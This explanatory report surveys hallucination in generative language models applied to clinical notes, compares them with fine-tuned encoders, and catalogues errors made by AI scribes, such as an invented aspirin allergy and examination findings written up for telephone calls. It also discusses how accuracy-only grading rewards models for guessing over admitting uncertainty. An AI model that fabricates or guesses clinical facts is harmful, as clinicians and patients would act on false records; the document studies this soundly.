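# Hallucination in generative language models used on clinical text, and the case for fine-tuned encoder models in decisions about patients

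## What are generative models and encoder models, and what do they do with clinical text?

A language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large collection of text. Hospitals and researchers use two kinds on medical records. A generative model writes new text, such as a summary of a hospital stay or a draft of a consultation note. An encoder model assigns labels or scores to existing text, for instance by marking which words name a drug. Generative models sometimes produce fluent statements that the record does not support. Researchers call this hallucination, and it raises the question of whether encoders, which are older and much smaller, are safer when a patient's treatment depends on the output.

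### Clinical text

Part of a medical record consists of structured fields, such as diagnosis codes and laboratory values, which ordinary software can process directly. The rest is prose. Doctors and nurses write progress notes, radiologists report on scans and pathologists on tissue samples, and at the end of a stay the hospital sends a discharge summary to the patient's own doctor. Clinicians still depend on this free text, as Livieratos, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing*, point out, because codes cannot convey the detail of a history or a plan. A short invented note gives an idea of what it looks like:

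> Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 52. Metoprolol 25 mg stopped last week; start bisoprolol 2.5 mg.

MI stands for myocardial infarction, a heart attack. Metoprolol and bisoprolol are beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The patient has no chest pain, the heart attack was the father's, and the metoprolol was stopped a week ago, but a plain keyword search still finds chest pain, a heart attack and two drugs here.

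Abbreviations are common in clinical text, and some have several meanings. MI, for example, can stand for myocardial infarction (a heart attack) or mitral insufficiency (a leaking heart valve). *Diagnosis decoded* (Frings, Rust et al., 2025) cites earlier studies which found that obscure, ambiguous or incorrect abbreviations were widespread in discharge summaries, and that they confused primary care doctors and led to worse outcomes for patients.

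Software can also misread negation. A radiologist who writes "no evidence of aortic dissection" is ruling out a tear in the body's main artery, but software that highlights only the last two words raises a false alarm. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* cites earlier work in which up to 40% of highlighted terms were false alarms of this sort. The ConText algorithm, an older, rule-based remedy described in *ContextD*, searches the sentence for trigger phrases such as "no signs of" or "ruled out" to determine whether a condition is negated, when it occurred and whom it concerns. Without a trigger, it assumes the condition is real, recent and the patient's own. If "father" were missing from its trigger list, it would attribute a father's heart attack to the patient.

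The records that a model works from are often wrong, partly because staff copy text from earlier notes and the copied text goes out of date. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) found in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* that half of the 33 billion words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. At one American intensive care unit, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, checked the copied passages in 173 notes by junior doctors against medication records, scan reports and signed orders. They found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most errors were omissions, but some were plain contradictions, such as a plan to continue heparin, a drug against blood clots, when the medication record showed that staff had stopped it. A single reviewer checked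 the notes at a single hospital, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

### Two ways to process a note

Both kinds of model work on tokens, the pieces a program first cuts the text into. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "bisoprolol" may be split into several. Nearly all current models of both kinds are transformers. A transformer holds a representation of each token, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer with information from other tokens. It gets this information through a mechanism called attention, and the two designs differ in which tokens attention can draw on.

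A generative model computes a probability for each token that might come next, using only the text so far (the instruction, the source text and its own output). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks the output against the patient's record.

An encoder's attention covers the words both before and after each word. In the invented note, the most important word for interpreting "Metoprolol" is "stopped", which comes after it. An encoder can include "stopped" in its representation of the drug name. A left-to-right model fixes that representation before it reaches "stopped", so it has to combine the two words at a later position. The encoder's output layer turns the representations into scores over a closed label set, which is a fixed list of permitted answers such as "drug", "problem" and "neither".

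The reference point for encoders is Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The smaller of its two versions, BERT-base, was the same size as OpenAI's GPT of that year and had nearly the same architecture, except that its attention ran in both directions. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT-base averaged 79.6 and GPT 75.1. Attention in both directions seemed to help at equal size, though the two models also differed in their training.

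Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on either side. Generative models are usually trained to predict the next token instead. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on labelled examples of one task. Fine-tuning the pretrained BERT takes little computing, at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors for any result in the paper. Labelling the examples takes more work. For *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (Katz, Dhankar and colleagues, 2026), two pharmacy students reviewed 1,085 Canadian primary care notes together and consulted a pharmacist on the difficult ones. A large generative model can often attempt the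 same task from a written instruction alone, which partly explains the popularity of such models.

Since 2018, generative models have grown much larger than encoder models. The encoder model BERT-base has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and BERT-large has 340 million. Google's medical generative model MedGemma comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a generative model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion, about 25,000 times as many as BERT-base.

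### From BERT to clinical encoders

Phrases like "start bisoprolol 2.5 mg" are rare in novels and encyclopaedias, so researchers soon began training BERT models on medical text. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes the models that followed. BioBERT continued BERT's pretraining on research abstracts and articles, and ClinicalBERT adapted the method to hospital notes. PubMedBERT was trained from scratch on biomedical literature, with a vocabulary built from that literature. GatorTron was trained on a much larger body of clinical text with the patients' identities removed.

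A more recent encoder is BioClinical ModernBERT, which has 150 million or 396 million parameters and can read a whole long note at once. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (*BioClinical ModernBERT*, 2025) trained it on 53.5 billion tokens and stress that its clinical text comes from 20 datasets, whereas earlier models tended to rely on one institution. By their token counts, though, more than 97% of that clinical text comes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two releases of one American hospital's database. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) introduces DoctoBERT, a pair of French encoders, and *The Word and the Way* (2026) introduces ChristBERT, a German one.

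Most of the research has been on generative models. Leiser, Guse and Sunyaev (2025), in *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care*, reviewed 114 health care studies and counted 139 uses of GPT-type models and 66 of BERT-type models. Researchers mostly chose GPT-type models for communication, such as answering patient questions, and BERT-type models for classifying text and discovering knowledge in it. Leiser and colleagues conclude that each type suits the work it was used for. That is a reasonable guess, but their evidence is mainly a count of researchers' choices, and they searched the literature in January 2024, before many of the models now in use existed.

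### Four tasks on one note

*Summarising* means restating the important content in fewer words. For the invented note, a generative model might write: "No chest pain. Father had a heart attack at 52. Switched from metoprolol to bisoprolol 2.5 mg." Even this harmless summary contains a small inference, "switched", because the note records one drug stopping and another starting without connecting them.

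*Named entity recognition* means finding each span, a stretch of text with a definite start and end, that mentions something of interest, and labelling its type. Here "chest pain" and "MI" (heart attack) are problems, and "Metoprolol" and "bisoprolol" are drugs. The type alone is not enough for clinical use. In 2010 the organisers of i2b2, a series of shared competitions on hospital text, had annotators also give every problem an assertion status. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* lists the permitted values as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or not associated with the patient. Here the chest pain would be labelled absent and the MI not associated with the patient.

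*Relation extraction* connects spans. It attaches 25 mg to metoprolol and 2.5 mg to bisoprolol. Attaching 25 mg to bisoprolol instead would give the patient ten times the intended dose. Relations between a drug and a symptom are even harder to extract because the two may be far apart in the note. Katz and colleagues looked for side effects behind medication changes much like this one and found that relation extraction was the weakest part of their system.

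*Entity linking* matches a mention to a code in a medical terminology, so that "MI", "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" all map to the same entry in SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical terms. The right code can depend on a word or two of context. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* gives the example of "trach", which has one code when it means the operation to make an opening in the windpipe ("now s/p trach") and another when it means the tube that goes into the opening ("assess for trach placement").

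Generative models can also do the last three tasks if the instruction asks for a list or a filled-in form instead of prose. Sounack and colleagues regard this as a workaround for tasks that suit encoders better, a view the results may or may not support.

### Hallucination and falsehood

Medical writers often use "hallucination" to mean a false statement by a model. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, define it as the generation of false or fabricated information. A narrower definition is more useful for work on records. In this sense, a hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the source text (the note, record or transcript the model was given) does not support, however plausible it sounds.

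A statement can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose a summary of the invented note adds "history of high blood pressure". Doctors often prescribe beta-blockers for high blood pressure, so the addition may well be true, but it is still a hallucination because nothing in the note supports it. Now suppose the note is wrong and the patient never stopped taking metoprolol. A summary with "metoprolol stopped" is then false but contains no hallucination. The findings of Grattan and colleagues on copied text make this second case plausible.

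*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), a study of one-sentence news summaries, found that over 90% of the additions that went beyond the article were wrong. The models were early ones and the texts were not medical. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that correct additions might improve a summary. They are less welcome in a medical record, because the next reader will take any guess, correct or not, for documented fact.

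Researchers disagree on what counts as hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) also separates hallucination from factual error, but it treats a model's training data as part of the source, so a statement supported by the training data but not by the note might not count as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) says that anyone who uses the term should first specify the reference for judging whether a statement is true. For clinical text, the source text is the practical reference because a doctor can check a summary against the note. Leaving something out of a summary, such as the father's heart attack, is a separate error called an omission.

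### Precision, recall and F1

Three figures recur in nearly every study of extraction. Suppose that a batch of notes mentions 50 drugs that the patients currently take. A system returns 40 drugs, of which 36 are right. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, 36/40 = 0.90. Recall is the share of true items that the system found, 36/50 = 0.72. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.72 / (0.90 + 0.72) = 0.80

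F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A system with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

The system with the highest F1 may not have the highest recall. When Katz and colleagues sorted notes by whether they described a drug side effect, one system had the best F1 (about 0.73) and another had the best recall (about 0.76), although the margins of error were wide. If a pharmacist reviews every flagged note, higher recall may matter more than higher F1. F1 also gives every item the same weight, so missing a blood thinner lowers the score as much as missing a vitamin tablet.

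### What rests on the output

The most direct use is the medication list. If metoprolol stays on the invented patient's list next to bisoprolol, a doctor may prescribe two beta-blockers at once. Allergy alerts work by comparing each new prescription with the allergies on file, so an allergy that appears only in the prose triggers no alert until a person or program extracts it. Sounack and colleagues mention another use, selecting patients for clinical trials. A trial that excludes people with a previous heart attack would wrongly turn this patient away if software attributed the father's heart attack to the patient.

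Livieratos and colleagues add triage, which means deciding who needs care first, and note that there is less evidence for such decision support than for summarising or extraction. Screening is a related task. *Automated HIV Screening on Dutch Electronic Health Records with Large Language Models* (2025) tests a 179-million-parameter encoder and the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma on the same records. Hospitals also need diagnosis codes for billing and statistics, and Frings and colleagues warn that discharge summaries lack a standard structure, which already makes coding harder.

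The case for using encoders in decisions about patients is that a model limited to marking spans of the source text or choosing from a fixed set of labels cannot invent statements, and that fine-tuning makes it accurate enough to rely on. However, an encoder can still miss a fact or mislabel it, and fine-tuned generative models sometimes extract information more accurately.

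## Why does a generative model state things the record does not say?

When a generative model summarises a note, the probability of each token depends partly on the note and partly on patterns from the model's training text. When the two conflict, the output sometimes follows the training text.

### From scores to words

At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the score of token i, then

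P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program either takes the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, a method called sampling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given (written "|") all the tokens before it:

P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

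The invented note reads "Metoprolol 25 mg stopped last week; start bisoprolol 2.5 mg." Suppose a model summarising it has written "The patient" and only three words can come next. The figures below are illustrative.

| Next word | Score from learned habit alone | Probability | Score with the note | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues | 3.0 | 0.82 | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| started | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
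| stopped | 0.5 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.35 |

Patients often take beta-blockers for years, so "continues" is much more probable than "stopped" before the note is taken into account. The note makes "stopped" five times as probable as it was, but that only raises it to 0.35, while "continues" is at 0.57. Suppose "metoprolol" has a probability of 0.60 after "continues" (bisoprolol could also follow) and 0.90 after "stopped". Then "continues metoprolol" has a probability of 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.342, and "stopped metoprolol" has a probability of 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315. The wrong statement is slightly more probable than the right one and reads just as well.

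Developers can adjust the choice with a setting called temperature, which divides all the scores before the softmax. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring word more likely, so it helps only if the right word already has the highest score. Here, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "continues" from 0.57 to 0.72 and make this error more common. If the note had instead raised the score of "stopped" to 4.5, sampling would still produce "continues" 18% of the time, and a temperature of 0.5 would cut that to about 5%.

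The division into habit and note is a simplification, but it has some basis in real networks. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that answers taken from a supplied passage depended largely on about ten attention heads. Answers from memory depended on more than 30, with little overlap between the two groups.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that generating text one token at a time gives no statistical reason for errors, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities. They accept that the procedure may matter in practice, given the limits on what a transformer can compute at each step. Other researchers blame the procedure because a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending.

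### The "Is it valid?" problem

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, whether or not the model has a source text.

Their argument links writing to a simpler task, sorting texts into valid and invalid ones. A model that writes only valid texts must in effect be able to tell them apart from invalid ones. If no pattern separates the two, the model will make mistakes when it writes. The theory uses these quantities:

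- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set.
- err is the probability that a text generated by the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on the "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test texts come from the same distribution as the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities provide the answers: a text counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|.
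- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to texts above that threshold and the share of genuine text that lies above it.

The result is a lower bound on the error rate:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A wrong text that passes the test has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in the model's output, but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The test can also reject valid texts if their probability is 1/|E| or less. If these make up 10% of genuine text, about 10% of a calibrated model's output must also fall at or below that threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output there, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

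For example, if err_iiv is 15%, the ratio |V|/|E| is 0.5% and δ is 2%, the model must make errors in at least (2 × 15) − 0.5 − 2 = 27.5% of its output.

The bound is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model that gave too much probability overall to the texts above the threshold could improve its training score by scaling that probability down. Later training can increase δ again. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else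 would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of language.

### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelt word that was not in its training data. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no way to tell the correct date from the 364 wrong ones.

The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing: if many of the items in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Kalai and colleagues use it to set a floor. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With the corrections included, the floor is

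err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. Here sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The corrections matter for small collections. With a perfectly calibrated model and a million examples, the 20% floor drops to about 8%. With a billion it is about 19%. The theory also gives a matching upper limit, since a calibrated model can get close to the floor.

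Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result for text generated without a prompt. Their example was posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The 2025 version adds prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that later experiments largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

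### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues also claim that hallucinations persist after this stage because most tests mark answers as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth might score it below an answer with factual errors.

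Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess earns 0.30 points on average, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses one point, a guess averages 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 points, and the model should abstain. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is better than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

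Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues measured the following:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if an error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

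In February 2026 the same team tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated that abstaining earned partial credit, the remedy improved every model's score. At the equivalent of a three-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

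This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix. It is weaker evidence that these scores are why hallucinations persist, because the team changed only the prompts and the scoring and did not train models under different rules. A similar incentive could exist in clinical work. If reviewers reward a draft note for completeness, an invented allergy status may score better than "not documented".

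### When the facts are in the prompt

A model that summarises a note does not need to recall the patient's drugs from training, because the note lists them. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors about a source it has been given. A program that can check summaries against the source can also discard those that fail. Kalai and Vempala also noted that OpenAI had reported larger reductions in errors about a given source than in errors of recall.

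The 2025 bound covers prompts, but this barely changes that conclusion. With prompts, the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays this is 2/364, counting "I don't know" as valid. A long note has an enormous number of acceptable summaries, perhaps more than a very short note has plausible wrong ones. If so, the ratio exceeds 1 and the bound sets no floor. A model can also learn to judge whether a note supports a statement, so err_iiv may be low. The theory therefore does not explain why a model would write "continues metoprolol" when the note records that the drug was stopped.

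This explanation applies better to facts that the note leaves out. Suppose a template has a heading for allergies and the note doesn't mention any. No amount of training text could reveal this patient's allergies, so the model is in the same position as when it is asked for a birthday it never saw in training. Any specific answer is a guess, and counts as a hallucination even if it happens to be correct. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this behaviour in three AI scribes, products that draft notes from consultations. Where a patient's name was inaudible, some drafts supplied one. The paper does not count how often the products left such gaps open.

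### Learned knowledge against the source text

Experiments are more informative than the bound about cases where a model contradicts a text it was given. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified general-knowledge questions that a model answered consistently, regardless of phrasing. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. They told the model to answer from the passage alone.

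All six models were less accurate when the passage contradicted their learned answer. The most advanced, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its learned answer. That figure probably overstates the risk in clinical notes, because a stopped beta-blocker is an ordinary event and the model has only an expectation about the patient, not a stored answer. The direction of the effect is still relevant because it persisted despite an explicit instruction to use only the passage.

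Models can also rely on a passage they were told to ignore. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to disregard the passage and answer from memory, a plausible contradiction in the passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes both models that ignore the context and models that follow it too closely, and reports that simple fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Instructions seem to change how much a model relies on the passage or on its memory, but they don't seem to make it use only one.

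Contradictions made little difference when the task was only to copy the relevant sentence out of the passage. The risk may therefore come more from asking a model to restate a text in its own words than from using a generative model.

Unsupported statements can also arise without any conflict. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that a hallucinating model makes almost no use of the source in machine translation, whereas in summarising it often attends to the right words and then infers more than they justify. "Switched from metoprolol to bisoprolol" is a harmless inference of this type, but "switched because of side effects" would be a riskier one.

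### Long notes and long summaries

Long records add to the difficulty. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) cites studies in which models summarised the beginning and end of a document more faithfully than the middle. If a model received all the notes from a two-week hospital stay in order, a drug change on the third day would fall in the middle.

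*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that the later sentences of long summaries tended to be less faithful to the source. A comparison with human-written summaries suggested that the decline was not simply a feature of summarising. One proposed explanation is that the model attends less to the source and more to its own earlier sentences as the output grows. An early statement that the patient "continues metoprolol" could then influence what the model writes about the treatment plan. The evidence comes from small open models with around 8 billion parameters, two of which showed contrasting trends, so the pattern may not hold in the largest current models.

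### Headings that invite an answer

Many clinical notes follow the SOAP format, which has sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician observes (objective), the assessment and the plan. Clinicians fill these sections with stock phrases. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a study of what medical models memorise, reproduces several, including a respiratory section that is "negative for" chronic cough, shortness of breath and coughing up blood. In one of its tests, ten standard sections accounted for 80.1% of the memorised tokens. In a model trained on such notes, a heading like "Respiratory" can make "negative for" very probable, even if nobody asked the patient about breathing.

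The note-writing prompt in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) forbids phrases such as "follow-up in N weeks" in the plan unless the conversation covered that specific action. The rule is probably there because models fill in the plan even when nobody has discussed one. Fox and colleagues also found that two of their three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. However, when they ran one product with two different templates, it made almost the same number of verified errors with each, 0.447 and 0.461 per note. Headings may well lead models to invent content, but the comparison did not include notes without headings.

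The format also makes it harder to say which additions are wrong. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a SOAP note requires clinical inference as well as repetition. Its rules allow a conclusion that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the symptoms, but not a drug, dose or test that nobody mentioned. This sensibly describes what doctors write under "assessment", but it means that the same prompt requires inference in one section and strict reporting in another, and a model may not keep the two apart.

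### What better models can and cannot fix

Some errors occur because the model is too weak for the task, and these should become less common as models improve. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 gave counts of 2 or 3 in ten trials, partly because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before its answer, spelled out the word and counted one D. Connecting "stopped" to the right drug in a crowded sentence is a similar problem, because the answer is in the text and a better model can find it.

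More reasoning does not always improve notes, however. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) had three models write SOAP notes from 326 consultations, most of them synthetic, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 0.515 to 0.454 on a combined measure of similarity to reference notes. The other two models' scores changed much less. Two generative models used as graders also preferred GPT-5.4's notes without reasoning. No clinicians took part, and these scores measure overall quality, so they do not show that reasoning caused more hallucinations.

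Making a model larger does not give it a fact that is in neither its training data nor the prompt. The bound implies that a base model will make some errors on such facts unless it gives up calibration in the sense of δ and abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. In a clinical note, abstaining means writing "not documented", unless the software can retrieve the missing fact from elsewhere in the record.

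A model that abstains when unsure gives far fewer false answers, but it also withholds some correct ones. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, it answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. A summariser that abstained as readily as GPT-5-mini did before that instruction would sometimes write "not documented" about an allergy that is in the note, and the next doctor might take that as a reason not to look.

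## What forms do unsupported statements take in medical text?

A model can write "continues metoprolol" about a patient who has stopped the drug, invent an allergy, attribute a relative's illness to the patient, or record a planned test as done. Some of these errors are much easier to spot than others, and some do much more damage if missed.

### A combined classification

Researchers sort these errors in different ways. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses four types for notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. A fabrication has no basis in the transcript, a negation error denies a relevant fact, a causal error supplies a cause that nobody stated, and a contextual error mixes unrelated topics. Fox and colleagues sorted the errors of the three AI scribes they tested into 17 narrower groups. In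 *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) used generative models to turn discharge summaries into dated timelines and wrote detailed codes for the errors this can introduce.

The table below merges the three schemes. Its examples are errors that a summary of this invented note could contain: "Denies chest pain. Father had MI at 52. Metoprolol 25 mg stopped last week; start bisoprolol 2.5 mg."

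| Type | Example of an error | Closest published category |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Allergic to aspirin" | Fabrication (Asgari and colleagues) |
| Reversed negation | "Reports chest pain" | Negation lost (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Wrong person or date | "Had a heart attack at 52" | Experiencer shifted (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Changed drug or dose | "Start bisoprolol 5 mg" | Dose or measured value wrong (Fox and colleagues) |
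| Changed status | "Bisoprolol given in clinic" | Plans or possibilities written as done or definite (Fox and colleagues) |
| Unsupported cause or diagnosis | "Metoprolol stopped because of dizziness" | Causality (Asgari and colleagues) |
| Invented code | A SNOMED CT code that does not exist | Drug and code terminology (Fox and colleagues) |

Contextual errors have no row of their own because they can fall under several types, depending on what the model has mixed up.

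Zhang and colleagues also separate added facts from changed ones. They class an unsupported statement as a changed fact if it is a distorted version of a statement in the source, and as an added fact if the source has no corresponding statement. They call only added facts hallucinations, but this report uses the term for both because the source supports neither. The distinction still matters to whoever checks the note, because they can compare a changed fact with the original but have to search the whole source to confirm that a fact was added.

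### Invented, reversed and altered facts

One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested made a real error like the aspirin allergy in the table. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so the entry could lead a doctor to withhold it. Another draft had "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, in place of an inaudible name. A reader would probably notice the strange name, but the allergy entry looks plausible.

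Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 sentences. Fabrications were the largest group, with 82, but the 56 negation errors worried them more. These errors contradicted what the doctor and patient had said, and most appeared in the plan, the section that sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. Someone who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is right. In an example from the history and examination given by Fox and colleagues, a patient reported inflamed knees and the doctor found them swollen and red, but the note said the patient denied both.

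Even small errors about people can matter. One scribe recorded a cancer in the patient's mother when it was the maternal grandmother who had it. Because the mother is a closer relative, this error could change a doctor's estimate of inherited risk.

Errors about dates are harder to judge. When a patient said that a pain had started "yesterday", one product wrote "August 9, 2026" because it counted back from the day the researchers played the recording. A scribe used in a real clinic has the date of the visit, so the same conversion would usually be correct. The draft that changed "last December" to December 2025 is harder to excuse, because the patient's stated age ruled out that year.

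Dates were also the main weakness in Zhang and colleagues' timelines. Of the 629 errors reviewers corrected, 608 concerned time. In 151 cases the model had put a date on a drug the patient was already taking before admission, which could make a long-standing treatment look like a new one. The task required a time label for each of nearly 16,000 events, so there were far more chances for date errors than in an ordinary summary.

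Changes to drugs and doses are often just as hard to see. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the scribe wrote "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the maximum dose. Another draft listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain. Zhang and colleagues found additions such as "twice a day" after drugs for which the source gave no frequency.

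Invented codes are a special case because the correct code is usually not in the note. In ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, I21 is an acute heart attack, I26 is a blood clot in the lungs, and I29 does not exist. Codes are arbitrary, so a model that has not learned one cannot work it out. Looking up the code will catch the error if the model writes I29, but if it writes I26 for a heart attack, the code is valid and only a comparison with the note will reveal the error.

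Fox and colleagues did not look for coding errors, so their results don't show how common these are. A study of a similar kind of identifier, the DOIs permanently assigned to published papers, suggests that models can invent them freely. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models questions about orthodontics and checked the references in the answers. They looked up all 143 DOIs from the answers in which software could not verify any references, and found that none of the DOIs existed.

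### Plans recorded as done, and reports recorded as findings

A note can name the right test, drug or symptom and still be wrong about its status. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the patient still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but the note listed it as performed in clinic that day. In another, the doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. The next doctor might look for an ECG result that does not exist, or assume that the patient is taking both drugs.

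The telephone consultations are a more serious example. A doctor cannot examine a patient by telephone, but two of the three scribes produced notes with examination findings. In one call about a rash, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still included a physical examination section describing the rash. The scribes had rewritten patients' descriptions of their symptoms as the doctor's observations.

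The description of the rash may have been accurate, but its source makes it an error, because later readers treat the examination section as a record of what a clinician saw or felt. They may then decide that nobody needs to look at the rash again. Fox and colleagues found about 13 distinct errors of this kind in ten consultations. They could not calculate a rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote.

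In the other case, the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately took it back ("sorry yeah not a thumb spica") and chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the products recorded the splint as treatment given, one of them as "Thumb spica applied". Some of the drafts contradicted their own plan sections.

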